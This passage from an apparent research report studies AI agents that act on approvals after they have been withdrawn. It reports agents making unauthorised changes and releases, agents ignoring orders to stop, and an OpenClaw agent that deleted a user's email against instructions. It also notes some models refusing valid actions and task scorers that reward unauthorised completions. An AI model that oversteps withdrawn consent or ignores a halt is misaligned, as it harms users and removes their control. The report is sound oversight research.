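The status tool also let agents discover changes that they otherwise could not have discovered. GPT queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorised completions fell from 25 to 2. Sonnet queried it in only a third of its runs and made 22 unauthorised completions, although it never made one after a notice. A model can therefore be very good at respecting a withdrawal it knows about and still often fail to check for one. A principal who relies on an agent to check a status tool takes a risk that a notice would mostly remove.

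Querying didn't always prevent unauthorised changes. Fable made an unauthorised change in 18 of its 27 answered runs with the tool, including one in which it didn't finish the task. It failed to query status after the withdrawal in only 14 runs, so in at least four it both queried and made an unauthorised change. In those runs, it may have queried only after the write.

GPT's good result also depends on the owner having made the change before GPT asked, since a query can't catch a later withdrawal.

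#### After a refusal

The protected service let no unauthorised change through, because it applied the same rule as the judge. These runs instead show what agents do after losing their authority. In 42 of each model's 108 runs with a change, the agent had a legitimate way to finish, such as renewing an out-of-date condition or completing a missing step. GPT finished with authority in 30 of the 42, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable did so in all 29 that its provider answered. Sonnet's low figure suggests a drawback to its caution, since it often left a task unfinished that it could have completed properly.

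### Full marks for ignoring a withdrawal

Tests that measure only whether an agent finishes its task can reward it for acting on an approval that no longer holds. τ-bench is a widely used test in which agents deal with simulated customers. Santos-Grueiro took three of its original shop tasks (changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order), kept the official scorer, and added a customer-account permission that could end partway through the task. GPT played the customer.

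In one version, the permission ended just before the agent's first change to the shop's database. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet made the change anyway in all three tasks, and the scorer gave all twelve runs full credit. Qwen, which rarely finished a task even with the permission intact, made one unauthorised change and got full credit for it.

The agents had no chance to notice a withdrawal that late, so the result is evidence about the scorer, which compares only the final contents of the database. In another version, the permission ended when the agent first checked the permission's status, and the reply showed that it had ended. The same four models made no changes in any of these twelve runs, and the scorer counted every run as a failure. A developer who picked the agent with the best score would therefore tend to pick one that missed or ignored withdrawals. Reporting separately whether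 each change was authorised would fix this.

### Releases after approval had ended

The experiment closest to this report's software release used OpenHands, an open-source system for coding agents. Agents had to fix an old bug in Requests, a popular Python library, then test the fix and publish it. A release service held one approval for production, the live version, and another for staging, a separate test version. The instructions named a command for checking an approval's status and told agents to publish to staging if they had lost approval for production.

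Each model did two such tasks twice under each of four conditions. The table combines the results for GPT, Fable and Sonnet, so each row covers 12 runs.

| Production approval | Does the service check it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Still valid | Yes | 12 published to production |
| Withdrawn without a signal | Yes | 11 published to staging, 1 stopped |
| Withdrawn visibly | Yes | 12 published to staging |
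| Withdrawn without a signal | No | 12 published to production without approval |

When the service didn't check approvals, all 12 releases whose approval had been withdrawn were published. Such a service publishes whatever an agent tries to publish, so it is more informative to ask why the agents tried. Unlike with a silent withdrawal in the service study, these agents could have discovered that the approval was gone, because they had a status command and their instructions mentioned it. But when the approval ended silently on the protected service, none of the agents used the command before first trying to publish.

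The code passed its tests in all of these runs, including the 12 unauthorised releases, so a reviewer who looked only at the software would have found nothing wrong.

Most agents handled a refusal well and turned to staging. But their instructions had told them to do that, so the result doesn't show how they would behave if they had to decide for themselves what to do next. Qwen and Gemma published anything in only 2 of their 32 runs, mostly because they reached the limit on run length, so their failure to publish isn't evidence that they had noticed a withdrawal.

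#### When the model gets no turn

Sometimes the agent's software gives the model no chance to check whether approval still holds. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, can pause a requested action until a person approves it. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each model chose its own tools for five ticket tasks, and the ticket's owner changed something during the pause. LangChain then carried out the approved action without giving the model another turn. All 28 writes that reached this point went through without authority. When the models repeated the tasks with an added check, it refused all 28.

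A model can also make its own approval out of date by grouping actions to save time, even if no one changes their mind and no outside event occurs. In one task, all five models requested two writes at once, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval, but LangChain carried it out anyway.

### Approvals already marked as invalid

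In a simpler test, the test software checked whether the agent's authority was still valid and showed the model the result. The model then had to commit the action or abort it, and could not check anything else. The test covered 54 synthetic tasks, each run once with valid authority and four times after a disruption such as an expired approval or a cancelled branch of work.

| Model | Committed when marked invalid | Committed when valid |
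|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 207 of 215 | 54 of 54 |
| Gemma | 0 of 215 | 25 of 54 |
| GPT | 4 of 215 | 0 of 54 |
| Fable | 8 of 128 | 26 of 33 |
| Sonnet | 0 of 215 | 22 of 54 |

A low number in the left-hand column is not enough to show that a model handles invalid approvals well. Every model except Qwen has one, but GPT also aborted all 54 valid actions, so its 4 out of 215 shows only that it almost never commits anything in this test. Gemma and Sonnet refused more than half of the valid actions. Fable distinguished best between valid and invalid authority, counting only the requests that its provider answered.

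Qwen completed the task in 262 of 270 runs, but only 55 of those 262 were authorised. A test that scored only task completion would have counted all 262 as successes.

GPT's stated reason for aborting was that it needed to check again, which the test didn't allow. That fits its behaviour in the service study, where it could check and nearly always did. The wording may also have mattered, since the option to go ahead was called "safe_commit" and a cautious model might avoid calling an action safe. The test is therefore better evidence that models can read a warning than of how they would balance caution against usefulness in a real job.

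### How far these results can be trusted

Santos-Grueiro wrote the service tasks and the authorisation rules, and added the permissions to τ-bench and OpenHands. Real principals rarely state as clearly as these rules do when an approval stops counting. An agent that has to work out for itself whether "go ahead with the release" still applies might do worse than the tested agents did. The experiments can't show how often approval is withdrawn in ordinary use, because the test caused every withdrawal. The two Anthropic models and GPT-5.6 Sol have successors, which may check approval more or less often.

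In the service study, each model did each task only once per condition, and the same model can behave differently on a second attempt. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents stay within what a user has asked for, and found that agents exceeded it in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. They then repeated 30 of their tasks three times with each combination of model and software. Agents finished the task within their authority in 75.7 percent of single runs, but did so all three times in only 63.6 percent of cases. A single good run is therefore fairly weak evidence that the agent will do the same next time.

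No task in that study has a user who withdraws permission partway through. Some tasks involve an old instruction that no longer applies, but the results don't report those separately. The study did record whether and when agents consulted the user. Agents overstepped in 14.0 percent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6 percent of the runs in which they didn't. But in 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both consulted the user and overstepped, it didn't consult the user until after it had first overstepped.

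### Other facts that change during a task

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the service study. In the most similar experiment, *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) changed a fact the agent had already seen and varied what the agent saw before it acted. The fact was a clinic's location or an insurance limit, so the experiment did not involve withdrawn consent.

In the clinic task, an agent had to book a suitable appointment, but the location of a session changed after the agent looked it up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 0 of 16 runs when the confirmation page added nothing, in 2 of 16 when the page reminded it to check and linked to the original record, and in 15 of 16 when the page showed the new location. The link resembles Santos-Grueiro's status tool, and the displayed location resembles the notice. Like Sonnet, Opus used new information when it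 received it but seldom looked it up. The link result is more striking because the page reminded the agent to check.

The insurance task gave a different result. The agent had to approve a claim for the amount claimed minus the deductible, up to the policy's current limit, and the limit changed after the agent read it.

| Model | Correct with nothing added | Correct when the policy appeared again |
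|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Here Opus 5 rechecked the policy without prompting. This may be because the instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, which the clinic instructions did not. But the tasks also differed in other ways, and Kadu and colleagues didn't test the wording separately. Santos-Grueiro's instructions also stated the rule, and most of the models in that study still didn't check, so clear wording is not enough for every model.

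Sonnet 5's improvement was significant in its planned test, but not after correction for all the comparisons in the work. Gemini's improvement was not significant with or without the correction. Gemini also received its screenshots differently from the Claude models, so the table isn't a fair ranking.

A changed location is easier to deal with than a withdrawn approval, because the agent can look up the new location and carry on, whereas after a withdrawal it may have to give up the task. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) had earlier studied changes like the one in location. They judged that in 56 of 66 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, something could change between when an agent read it and when the agent relied on it. Their experiments with GPT-4o tested ways to detect or shorten that gap, not how an agent responds to a withdrawal.

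### Requests to stop

An instruction to stop is closer to a withdrawal of consent, and some models ignore it. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) asked agents to run a routine health check on a server, then told them after their first or second command that the operation had been halted and they should run nothing more. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both fairly old models, did not stop in any of 40 runs. They ran about two and a half more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job.

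How the message arrived affected whether the models mentioned it, but not whether they obeyed. They acknowledged it in 0 of 20 runs when it appeared at the end of a command's output, and in all 20 when it arrived as a message in the conversation. Even then they carried on, often finishing the check before mentioning the halt. An agent's acknowledgement of a withdrawal is therefore poor evidence that it has stopped.

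Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same server, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. In a simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped in every run, and the other five each stopped in 0 to 5 of 20. Claude Sonnet 5 was one of those five, so the models' age can't fully explain the results.

These rates are far worse than those for Santos-Grueiro's notice. One likely reason is that the models in the service study had been instructed that their authority depended on continuing approval, so they learned from the notice that a condition they already knew about had failed. Munirathinam's agents had no such rule and had to decide whether an unexpected message outranked their task. Ignoring commands in a tool's output can be sensible, since attackers plant instructions there. Neither experiment tested these explanations, but it would probably help for a principal to tell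 the agent in advance what a withdrawal looks like and that it overrides the task.

When the request comes may also matter. In a separate test, a server told agents before they began any work that automated access was forbidden. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs and GPT-4o in 15 of 20, though the same models wouldn't abandon a half-finished job. If this holds more widely, agents are least likely to respect a change of mind during a long task, when users have also had more time to reconsider.

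Munirathinam also had the agent's own software watch for the halt message and end the run when it appeared. This stopped all 120 runs, compared with 28 of 120 when the models decided whether to stop. The result was guaranteed because the software never gave the model another turn after the message appeared. This method depends on the message reaching software that the operator controls.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on website tasks that simulated users interrupt, sometimes to retract part of their request. An agent succeeds if it achieves what the user finally wanted. After a retraction, agents that never received the new message often succeeded anyway, so a high score on retractions doesn't show that an agent would respect a withdrawal of permission.

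### Withdrawals that the system already knows about

An agent can also act on a stale approval after the withdrawal has reached its memory. Many agent memory systems mark outdated facts as invalid instead of deleting them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five such systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, and tested them with nine models. None of the systems enforced the revocation by default. The revoked policy came back in searches, ranked above its replacement, and led agents to take the unsafe action. Shen and colleagues propose placing a filter between the agent and its memory to hold back revoked records.

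*Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) reports an episode in which a user asked a home assistant to turn on the living-room camera and stream the picture to their phone. Another resident had withdrawn consent for cameras in that shared room, but the model, a version of Gemma 4, proposed the stream anyway. The camera started streaming on a system that didn't check the residents' consent, while a system that did check refused an identical proposal. The user couldn't consent on the other resident's behalf, so that resident's only protection was the check at the camera. A single episode can't show how often this happens.

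## Stale approvals in deployed products

Experimenters can withdraw an approval whenever they like, but finding out whether approvals outlive consent in products that people use requires looking at security advisories and reported incidents. An advisory is a notice that describes a software flaw and usually gives the version that fixes it. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 advisories from three products: Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent; OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers; and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the approval never covered what the product did. In the other five, the product acted on an approval even though something had changed since it was given.

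### How the survey chose its cases

Santos-Grueiro fixed the selection rules before reading the advisories. To qualify, an advisory had to name a version with a fix, a permission (an approval, a list of allowed commands or an operator's policy), and a lasting effect outside what that permission covered. The rules excluded errors in parsing commands, forged approvals, approvals that an agent gave itself, and actions that ran with no approval at all. Santos-Grueiro also left out four ambiguous advisories. A language-model agent separately applied the rules and agreed on 18 of the 21 decisions.

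Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Cursor and Claude Code have two each. OpenClaw isn't necessarily the least safe of the three, since a product can have more advisories because more people examine it or its maintainers publish more of what they find. The list is also incomplete, because Santos-Grueiro found other authorisation problems during the work and reported them privately.

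The survey is good evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen, because the advisories identify the faulty check and the version that corrected it. It can't show how common the failures are, because advisories don't normally record how many approvals people gave or how many led to something they hadn't approved.

### Approvals that never covered the action

OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes one of the 12, in which a user's approval to run a command on one machine did not record which machine, so it could count for another machine in the same group. In another, OpenClaw's approval prompt left out some of the command's arguments, so the program ran more than the user had approved. A Claude Code user who approved a plugin at one exact revision could instead get the latest revision from a branch with the same name.

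The mismatch already exists when the user approves, so even an agent that acted a millisecond later would have acted without consent. Expiry dates and faster notices would not have prevented this. In six of the 12 cases, the fix records more detail with the approval or shows the user more before asking. Most of the other fixes compare what is about to run with what the user approved.

### Approvals that outlived a change

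The five remaining advisories involve a delay between approval and action. The vendors' labels support this division, since they classed four of these five, and none of the other 12, as "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaws, the standard name for flaws in which a check goes out of date before the program relies on it.

OpenClaw's queue is the case closest to a withdrawal of consent. An operator can set a policy on which commands the agent may run on connected machines, and OpenClaw can hold a command and deliver it later. According to GCVE's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026), OpenClaw could still deliver a queued command after the operator had tightened the policy to forbid it. Since version 2026.3.22, OpenClaw has checked each queued command against the current policy at delivery. Santos-Grueiro points out that a smaller gap remains between delivery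 and the moment the receiving machine runs the command.

Another advisory, GitLab's *OpenClaw's system.run approvals did not bind mutable script operands* (2026), describes how a script could change after a user approved the command to run it but before OpenClaw did so. Because the command only named the script, it still matched the approval word for word. OpenClaw now takes a snapshot of the script at approval and refuses to run a version that differs.

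That fix took two attempts. The maintainers' first version, on 7 March 2026, covered shell scripts and a few other kinds. A review the next day found that it missed scripts for Bun and Deno, two programs that run JavaScript, and the maintainers added those on 9 March. OSV's *OpenClaw*, which is not among the 17, describes the same flaw with other script-running tools. The flaw is difficult to fix because the software has to recognise every part of a command that refers to something changeable, including the program's name. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a case in which the name in an approved command could later lead to a different program.

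Users connect Cursor to outside tools through entries in a configuration file, each containing the command that starts a tool. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) records that Cursor versions up to 1.2.4 did not ask for approval again if someone edited an entry after the user had approved it. Since version 1.3, a changed entry has needed a new approval.

In the script and Cursor cases, nobody had changed their mind. The user may still have been happy with the script they approved, but a different script ran. The queue case is the only one where a principal, the operator, withdrew permission, and it was a general permission rather than approval of a particular action. The survey shows that approvals in real products stay in force after the facts behind them change, but it contains no example of an agent carrying out a specific action after the user approved it and then withdrew that approval.

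Jenkins, an older program that automates the building and testing of software, provides a clearer example of withdrawn approval. Administrators can approve scripts and later revoke the approval. According to a 2024 Jenkins advisory, users could rebuild an earlier run even though its script was no longer approved. Santos-Grueiro tested the versions before and after the fix and found that only the earlier one allowed the rebuild after approval was revoked. Jenkins isn't an AI agent, but an agent that saves approved work and resumes it later also needs to check that the approval still holds.

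### How long approvals last in current tools

These fixes tie an approval more closely to what the user approved, but they don't limit how long it lasts. In a coding agent, an approval given with one click can last indefinitely.

When Claude Code asks to run a shell command, the user can often choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Anthropic describes that choice as permanent for the project and command. Claude Code saves it as a rule in a settings file, and the rule applies to future sessions anywhere in the same code repository. Permission to edit files, however, ends with the session.

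The program around the model enforces these rules, so a user can't withdraw one by telling the model. Suppose a user permanently allows a test command and later writes "stop running the tests". The message may influence what Claude tries to do, but the rule still permits the command. Anthropic directs users to remove the rule in a permissions menu instead. The removal takes effect from Claude's next tool call, even in the middle of a turn. Before version 2.1.234, Claude Code delayed the menu command until the turn finished, so an unwanted permission could stay in force through a long stretch of work.

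Conditions attached to an approval can also arrive too late. Claude Code lets a user add a comment when approving an action, but it runs the action first and sends the comment to the model after the result. If a user answers "yes, but wait for the backup to finish", the action runs without waiting.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also saves allowed commands so that future runs can skip the prompt. It saves them in the user's settings rather than the project's. OpenAI says that Codex scans its rule files at startup, and the instructions for adding a rule end with a restart. A deleted rule may therefore still apply until the user restarts Codex. A guide hosted by Mintlify describes a shorter-lived approval, which covers identical operations until the user restarts the program.

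Developers who build their own agents choose approval rules through a toolkit, such as the OpenAI Agents SDK. In that SDK, an approval normally covers one tool call, which the software identifies by a number. Another setting approves every call to the same tool for the rest of the run. The SDK stores that decision with the run's saved state, so the approval is still there if a developer pauses the run and resumes it a month later.

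| Tool | How long an approval can last | What the tool checks again when it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Once; until the session ends for file edits; permanently for saved commands | The current rules at each call, and whether a file's path still leads to the same place |
| Codex | Once; until restart; across future runs for saved commands | The documentation does not state what a one-time approval is tied to |
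| OpenAI Agents SDK | One call, or the rest of the run | The stored decision for that call and its arguments |
| LangChain | Until the paused call resumes | Neither the approval policy nor outside facts |
| OpenHands | Until the pending actions run | Neither the approval policy nor outside facts |

The entries for LangChain and OpenHands, and most of the right-hand column, come from Santos-Grueiro, who examined versions current in October 2026. LangChain's approval feature matches each "approve" to a waiting call by its position in the list. OpenHands runs every pending action once the user confirms. LangGraph, a related toolkit for agents that pause and resume, keeps an approval with no expiry date and no way to withdraw it.

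Even the tools that recheck something mostly rely on their own records. Claude Code detects when a file path now leads elsewhere, and the Agents SDK can check whether a call's arguments match the ones a person approved. Neither check would reveal that the person had changed their mind. Removing a saved rule in Claude Code takes effect on the next call, but the user has to remember that the rule exists, and may well have forgotten it months after clicking "don't ask again."

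### An agent that lost its instructions

In the best-known incident of this kind, an agent lost an instruction to wait for approval and then kept going when told to stop. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw to sort her email. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but when Yue connected it to her much larger main inbox, it began deleting messages.

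In a post reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue says she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. Accounts differ on how much she lost. TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that it deleted her entire inbox. The smaller loss seems more likely, because one command in Yue's screenshots would have spared recent messages and anything on a list to keep.

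Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the deletions to context compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session approaches that limit, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, and in this case the shorter version apparently left out Yue's instruction to wait. This would also explain why weeks of success on the test inbox did not predict the failure, since that inbox may have been too small to trigger compaction.

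This was a failure of recall rather than a case of stale approval, because Yue had not approved the deletions and so had no consent to withdraw. With a complete log, the agent could have seen, without hearing from anyone, that it had been told to wait and that no go-ahead had arrived. After compaction, its local state may have been the same as if Yue had asked it to clear out old email.

The proof about remembering an approval assumes perfect recall, so it doesn't cover this failure. A better memory would have helped in Yue's case. So would a rule in the program itself that blocks any deletion until the user confirms, because compaction can't remove a rule kept outside the model's context.

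### An order to stop that had no effect

Once the deletions had begun, Yue needed the agent to act on a new message as well as remember her original instruction. Willison describes screenshots in which she repeatedly tries to stop the agent while it keeps issuing commands. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her telling the agent afterwards that she couldn't stop it until she killed all the processes on the computer.

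Here the withdrawal apparently failed to reach the part of the system doing the work, like the delayed notice in the software release. The screenshots don't show where it failed. OpenClaw may have held Yue's messages until the model finished its current work, or the model may have received them and carried on, as several models did in Munirathinam's tests. A stop button that ends the running program would work in either case, provided the user can reach it. Yue had to cross her home to the computer to do the equivalent.

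The two failures also need different fixes. Keeping the instruction to wait would have prevented all the deletions. A working stop command would have saved only the emails not yet deleted, but it would also protect users who clearly approved an action and then changed their minds.

Afterwards, the agent admitted that it had violated Yue's instruction and promised not to do so again. The admission doesn't show that the instruction was in the agent's context while it was deleting email, because Yue had just told the agent what it had done. The promise is also weak evidence of how the agent will behave, because a later compaction could remove it from the context.

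Yue's account includes screenshots, and publishing it was against her professional interest, so there is little reason to doubt that the incident happened. But we can't tell from it how often OpenClaw loses instructions or fails to stop, because an alignment director struggling to stop an email agent is much more likely to make the news than thousands of uneventful sessions.

### Email that remained after access ended

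In August 2026, testers of Instinct, a personal assistant that can manage email and book travel, raised a different problem. Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company, disconnected Instinct from her Google account, and three hours later it summarised her email.

Some reports suggest that Instinct kept reading inboxes after users had revoked access, including OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor. AI Incident Database's *Instinct AI Personal Assistant Reportedly Summarized an AI Product Founder's Retained Emails* gives a more careful account. It reports that Vo said the Google connection was off but Instinct had kept copies of her email for later searches. The last stored message reportedly dated from before she disconnected. There is no confirmation that Instinct accessed her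 Gmail account afterwards.

The withdrawal therefore seems to have worked at Google, where most systems would check it. A status query would have correctly shown that Instinct had lost access, but Instinct could still produce the summary because it no longer needed access.

Whether Instinct acted without consent depends on what Vo withdrew. Disconnecting an account could mean "collect no more of my email" or "stop using the email you already have", and a single switch on a settings page doesn't distinguish them. Most people who disconnect an assistant probably expect both. A company that wants to keep its copies of the email could ask about them separately when the user disconnects. Until the user answers, it is safer to assume that permission to use the copies has ended too.
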